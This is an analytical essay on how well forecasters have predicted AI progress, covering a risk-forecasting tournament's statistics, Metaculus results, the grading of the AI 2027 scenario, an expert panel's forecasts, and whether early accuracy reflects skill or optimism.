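The tournament was also too small to reliably detect a weak correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and the true correlation must be at least 0.21 for the tournament to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Luck on the 38 questions would make any correlation look weaker. If skill accounted for 40% of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as only 0.15.

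The risk estimates may be unreliable too. In the institute's survey of the general public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the wording probably affected tournament participants less, since many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody has measured how much less it affected them. Karger says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, because most of their evidence comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%.

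### Do the results support reciprocal scoring?

Hadshar mentions evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. If that was true in the tournament, and if forecasting skill led the best reciprocal scorers to lower estimates of risk, we might expect people who were accurate on short-range questions to give lower estimates too, but they did not. One explanation is that the reciprocal scores partly measured something other than forecasting skill, such as knowing what superforecasters tend to think.

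But the two findings don't strictly conflict. Suppose reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.4 with both short-range accuracy and low estimates of risk. If accuracy was related to the estimates only through whatever the reciprocal scores measured, its correlation with low estimates would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A study of 169 people would fail to detect a correlation that small about 45% of the time.

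The institute's summary of the grading doesn't compare each person's reciprocal score with their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, which would be the most useful comparison, but the results for the two groups offer a rough substitute. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but they were about as accurate overall and less accurate about AI. An organiser who had used reciprocal scores to decide which group to trust about AI progress would have chosen the less accurate one. This shows that the method can favour a group that shares a mistaken view, as theory predicts, though four closely related questions are too few to show that it usually picks the wrong people.

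### What will the 2030 questions test?

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, an observer who trusted the two groups equally should become 90% confident in the experts' view of how soon AGI would come. If he doesn't, the observer's confidence in the experts should fall only from 50% to 48%. The answer will also depend on Bostrom's judgement of what counts as AGI.

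Another question is when developers will first train a single AI system that can pass four tests. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such a system would exist by 2060. Other questions cover American spending on computing research, the software and information industries' share of the US economy, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. The questions outside AI cover topics such as global temperatures, public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

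These answers will let researchers compare the same people's accuracy at about two years and at eight, which the 2025 grading could not do. In the earlier example of how luck hides a real link, detecting a correlation of 0.24 took about 130 forecasters, so 169 should be enough if the link is that strong. Researchers will need to analyse the AI questions separately, because one lucky guess about the pace of AI progress could raise a person's scores in both years. It will be better evidence of general skill if people who were accurate about AI in 2024 are also more accurate about temperatures and health emergencies in 2030.

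The Forecasting Research Institute also intends to test whether intersubjective forecasts, or predictions of other people's views, are early indicators of reliability. In 2030, it can check whether the people who best predicted others' views in 2022 also made more accurate forecasts about 2030. Nobody has yet run such a test over a comparable period. The institute can repeat it when the questions about 2050 resolve.

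Much of the disagreement about 2100 would remain even if one group's forecasts for 2030 proved clearly more accurate. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters turn out to have expected AGI far too late, they can accept the earlier date and still put the risk at a sixth of the experts' figure.

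## How have multi-year AI forecasts fared so far?

Forecasting platforms, an expert panel and the writers of a well-known scenario have published many other AI predictions that people can now grade. Most had horizons of one to three years. They show roughly how large the errors are, and a few also show whether an observer could have used forecasters' earlier records to pick the better forecasts.

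### Metaculus's questions about AI

In 2023, Metaculus analysed the resolved AI questions on its site. The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. Metaculus graded both the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and then pushes the result towards 0 or 100%.

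For numbers and dates, the site used the continuous ranked probability score. A forecast over a range of values implies a probability that the answer will fall below each possible value, such as 10 or 20. The score is the average Brier score of all those implied forecasts.

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
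| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline says 50% to every yes-or-no question and treats all values in a numerical question's range as equally likely.

The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.237 in an analysis of a small subset of the questions, and critics called its forecasts "near chance". Metaculus replied that any forecaster would score poorly on uncertain questions. In a simulation where the community's probabilities were exactly right, its Brier score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

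The reply is fair, but both baselines are easy to beat. If 30% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "yes", someone who answered 30% every time would score 0.21, about the same as the community. The scores are also averaged over the whole time each question was open, so they mix forecasts made long in advance with forecasts made days before the question resolved.

Comparing the two combined forecasts gives a rough test of whether track records help. Together, giving extra weight to people with good records and pushing the forecasts towards the extremes improved the score on yes-or-no questions by 12% but worsened it on numbers and dates by 7%. Metaculus noted that the community was already overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that pushing forecasts further increased the overconfidence. The weighting may have helped in both cases, but the published scores don't separate its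 effect from that of the push.

Few of these questions had long horizons. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, but the longest-range ones could not yet have reached their resolution dates.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger study from October 2026, which covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas, so good calibration across all the questions doesn't rule out a consistent error on one subject.

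### The same quantities one and three years ahead

In 2022, Metaculus began a tournament on 30 measures of human progress from Our World in Data, a site that publishes statistics on global problems. Forecasters estimated each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Short-range and long-range questions usually differ in difficulty, but asking about the same measures for every date removes much of that problem.

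According to Metaculus's report on the tournament, anyone could enter the public tournament, where each question attracted 19 people on average. Nearly 20 professional forecasters separately answered 20 of the questions. Metaculus chose professionals who each ranked in the top 2% of its users and had forecast on at least 75 resolved questions over a year or more. The tournament offered prizes of $8,000 for accuracy about 2023 and another $8,000 for 2025. For the later years, forecasters could win money only for their comments.

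The table compares the two groups' median forecasts with the outcomes for four of the quantities. The figures for AI training are estimates because companies rarely publish the actual numbers.

| Quantity | Year | Professionals | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects launched into space | 2023 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,903 |
| | 2025 | 4,300 | 4,000 | 4,510 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions, billion tonnes | 2023 | 37.7 | 36.4 | about 37.4 |
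| | 2025 | 38.1 | 36.2 | about 38.1 |
| Fastest supercomputer, 10¹⁸ operations a second | 2023 | 1.5 | 1.3 | about 1.2 |
| | 2025 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest AI training run, 10²⁵ operations | 2023 | 0.65 | 1.3 | about 5 |
| | 2025 | 2.9 | 6.6 | about 50 |

The professionals did better than the public on space launches and emissions but worse on AI training in both years. Their median for AI training was too low by a factor of about eight for 2023 and 17 for 2025, while the public's was too low by factors of about four and eight. Both groups expected the largest run to grow a little more than twofold a year between 2023 and 2025, but it grew about threefold a year. The forecasters with a good general record therefore did better on two of these subjects and worse on AI training, though four quantities are too few to establish a pattern.

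Many of the other forecasts, such as those for population and fertility, were close, but anyone who extended the trend would have come close too. Both groups did worse on politics, where they expected at least a billion people to live in liberal democracies in 2025. The number was about 0.6 billion, largely because the researchers who keep the count no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy.

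The tournament's design would also allow a comparison between each person's accuracy for 2023 and for 2025, but nobody appears to have published one. The result would be hard to interpret, partly because with 20 professionals, the true correlation would have to be about 0.59 for an 80% chance of detecting it. Also, the 2025 value of most quantities builds on the 2023 value, so someone who got 2023 right by luck would have an advantage for 2025.

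### How fast did AI 2027 come true?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which by simple division is a pace of about 0.2. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion,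 slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure was about 0.65. They preferred to average within categories first, but giving every prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. By July 2026, new data had raised the estimate to about 0.75. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

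A pace can be converted into new dates by dividing the predicted time from publication to each event by the pace. The scenario was published in April 2025, 21 months before its fastest phase was due to begin in January 2027. At a pace of 0.65, that phase would begin after 21/0.65 = 32 months, in about December 2027. At 0.75, it would begin after 28 months, in August 2027. These dates assume that everything runs late by the same proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, so they moved the start of the phase to mid-2028.

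The grading gives only limited support to the claims about 2027. Most of the measurable predictions for 2025 extended existing trends, while the later claims depend on AI speeding up AI research, which had hardly begun in 2025. The closest measure of that speedup is uplift, or how much faster AI makes research and development, and its graded pace was only 17%. One of the scenario's writers said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from a lower estimate of where uplift had started, not from slow growth. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, added in replies to readers that nobody has good measurements of uplift.

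Nine months after the grading, the same quantity appeared to be ahead of schedule. METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance.

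An interim grade was therefore a poor guide to the quantity that matters most for the rest of the scenario. The November estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the claim that AI would noticeably accelerate AI research by late 2026. The further claim that this acceleration leads to superintelligence within about a year is still untested.

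### A forecaster with an earlier record

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, published an earlier five-year AI forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. He assessed it in an Asterisk interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Someone deciding in April 2025 whether to take *AI 2027* seriously could have checked most of the 2021 essay against events and used the result as an early score.

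Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's predictions by subject. Kokotajlo predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write out their reasoning, then work as agents. He also got the size of the largest training run of 2024 about right, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The professional forecasters in the Our World in Data tournament expected only 2.9 × 10²⁵ for 2025.

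His political and cultural predictions did much worse. He expected a larger surge of AI propaganda than the one that came, and he expected the internet to divide into separate ideological networks, which it didn't. *AI 2027* had a similar weakness. It predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

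A reader who trusted Kokotajlo because of his essay would have gotten better forecasts of AI capabilities than most experts were giving. But this is a single case, and people remember the essay because so much of it came true. A fair test would collect every detailed AI forecast from 2021, including the forgotten ones, and check whether the most accurate writers were still the most accurate after 2025.

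### What an expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that began in 2025. Each month, the institute asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and others for forecasts and the reasons behind them. It also asks superforecasters and the public some of the same questions. Because the survey is long, the institute can track how individuals change their forecasts and who turns out to be accurate.

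*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first results and found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of their forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that leaders of AI companies were describing.

The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and its headline result misleadingly stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel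 to call it rapid, would therefore have answered 23%. The institute corrected its report. Answers to reciprocal scoring questions are easy to misread in the same way, because they also predict other people's opinions.

Many of the panel's early forecasts already look too low. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own as a panel member, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The 14% in the table is the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the other figures come from Todd.

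| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Below 32% for most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
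| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The errors on the two benchmarks are very large, while those on work and revenue are much smaller. Todd suggests one reason is that benchmark scores can grow by a roughly constant factor, so going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see the first rise as two points of progress and expect a score of 10% to reach only 12% in the same time.

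Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same panellists' accuracy on earlier and later questions, so a funder can't yet use the panel to decide which forecasters to trust.

### How the wording of a question changes the grade

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

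The researchers' median date of 2054 is only the point by which they thought the event as likely as not. They seem to have been wrong by 28 years, but someone with that median may still have seen a small chance of success by 2026. A forecast's score also depends heavily on the form of the question. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a coin flip. Todd gave only a 7% chance by December 2027, and his score is 0.86. His question had an earlier deadline, so he may have expected the event no later than the median expert did.

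Early grading favours people who expected fast progress, as it did with the tournament's Olympiad question. If another group had confidently but wrongly predicted 2035, its mistake would not show for another nine years.

### Who came closest?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. Events they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

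Superforecasters have the best general track records, so this ordering is the opposite of what those records would suggest. It is consistent with the professionals' large error on AI training in the Our World in Data tournament, and with the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier finding that superforecasters were further off than experts on AI benchmarks. Todd compares groups, so his review doesn't show whether the superforecasters with the best individual records did better or worse than the rest.

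Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of using a computer (60% against an actual 72.6%), and for Cybench, a test of hacking (62% against 82%). Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the same survey's forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%) and too low by about half for AI companies' revenue.

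The favourable assessment of company leaders depends on grading their predictions by how late they came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead grades famous predictions by whether they came true by their deadlines, and its results are much less favourable. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true in time. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

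Five well-known claims are a poor sample, but the disagreement is also about how to score near misses. The Ledger gives a forecast that misses its deadline by two months the same mark as one that misses by 20 years. The forecast that was two months off may still be very useful to someone who only wants to know roughly how fast AI is moving, though perhaps not to someone who has to act by a certain date.

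It is also unclear how to apply Todd's correction to longer forecasts. If company leaders' predictions take one to three times as long as stated to come true, a four-year prediction should come true in four to 12 years. If they come true up to a year late whatever the horizon, it should come true in four to five years. Both rules give the same range for predictions made six months ahead, so those predictions can't show which rule is right.

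### Does one fast period reward skill or optimism?

All these results depend heavily on how fast AI improved between 2022 and 2026. A forecaster who expects rapid change in everything would have done well over those years, and so would one who understood AI. If progress had slowed, the first forecaster would have done badly.

Results that share one trend count as little more than one piece of evidence, as with the tournament's AI questions. If the optimists gave fast progress a 60% chance and the sceptics gave it 30%, an observer who had trusted them equally should be about 67% confident in the optimists' view after seeing fast progress, even if ten benchmarks rose together.

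Optimists can reply that the fast growth was visible in advance. Nardo credits the best AI forecasters with extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and taking the results seriously even when they sounded like science fiction. This method worked better than assuming that such growth had to stop.

In early 2025, forecasters could choose between two trend lines, a slower one from the years before 2024 and a faster one since. Todd says that he often forecast something halfway between them because he couldn't tell which would continue. The choice matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for AI's coding time horizon (the length of task it can complete) from 5.5 months to four. Over two years, a doubling time of 5.5 months means growth by a factor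 of about 21, and one of four months means a factor of 64. Over six years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 30. People who chose the faster line have been right so far, but they have faced only one such choice.

Researchers could separate skill from optimism by checking forecasts of things that moved slowly during the same period. Todd correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, so he was not optimistic about everything. But most other forecasters expected the same, so this doesn't help to rank them. SWE-bench Verified is more useful because people who expected fast progress on every benchmark overestimated scores on it.

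Predictions from a slower period would also help. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Ledger counts this as a miss. Optimism did well after 2022, but it did badly on this question, which had a longer horizon than almost any forecast Todd reviewed.

Nardo expects politics, economics and international relations to have a growing influence on how AI develops. Forecasters can't predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or how the public will react to an accident, by extrapolating a trend. People who have excellent records of forecasting benchmark results have no comparable record on such questions. Superforecasters predicted benchmark results badly, but they earned their reputation on questions much more like these.
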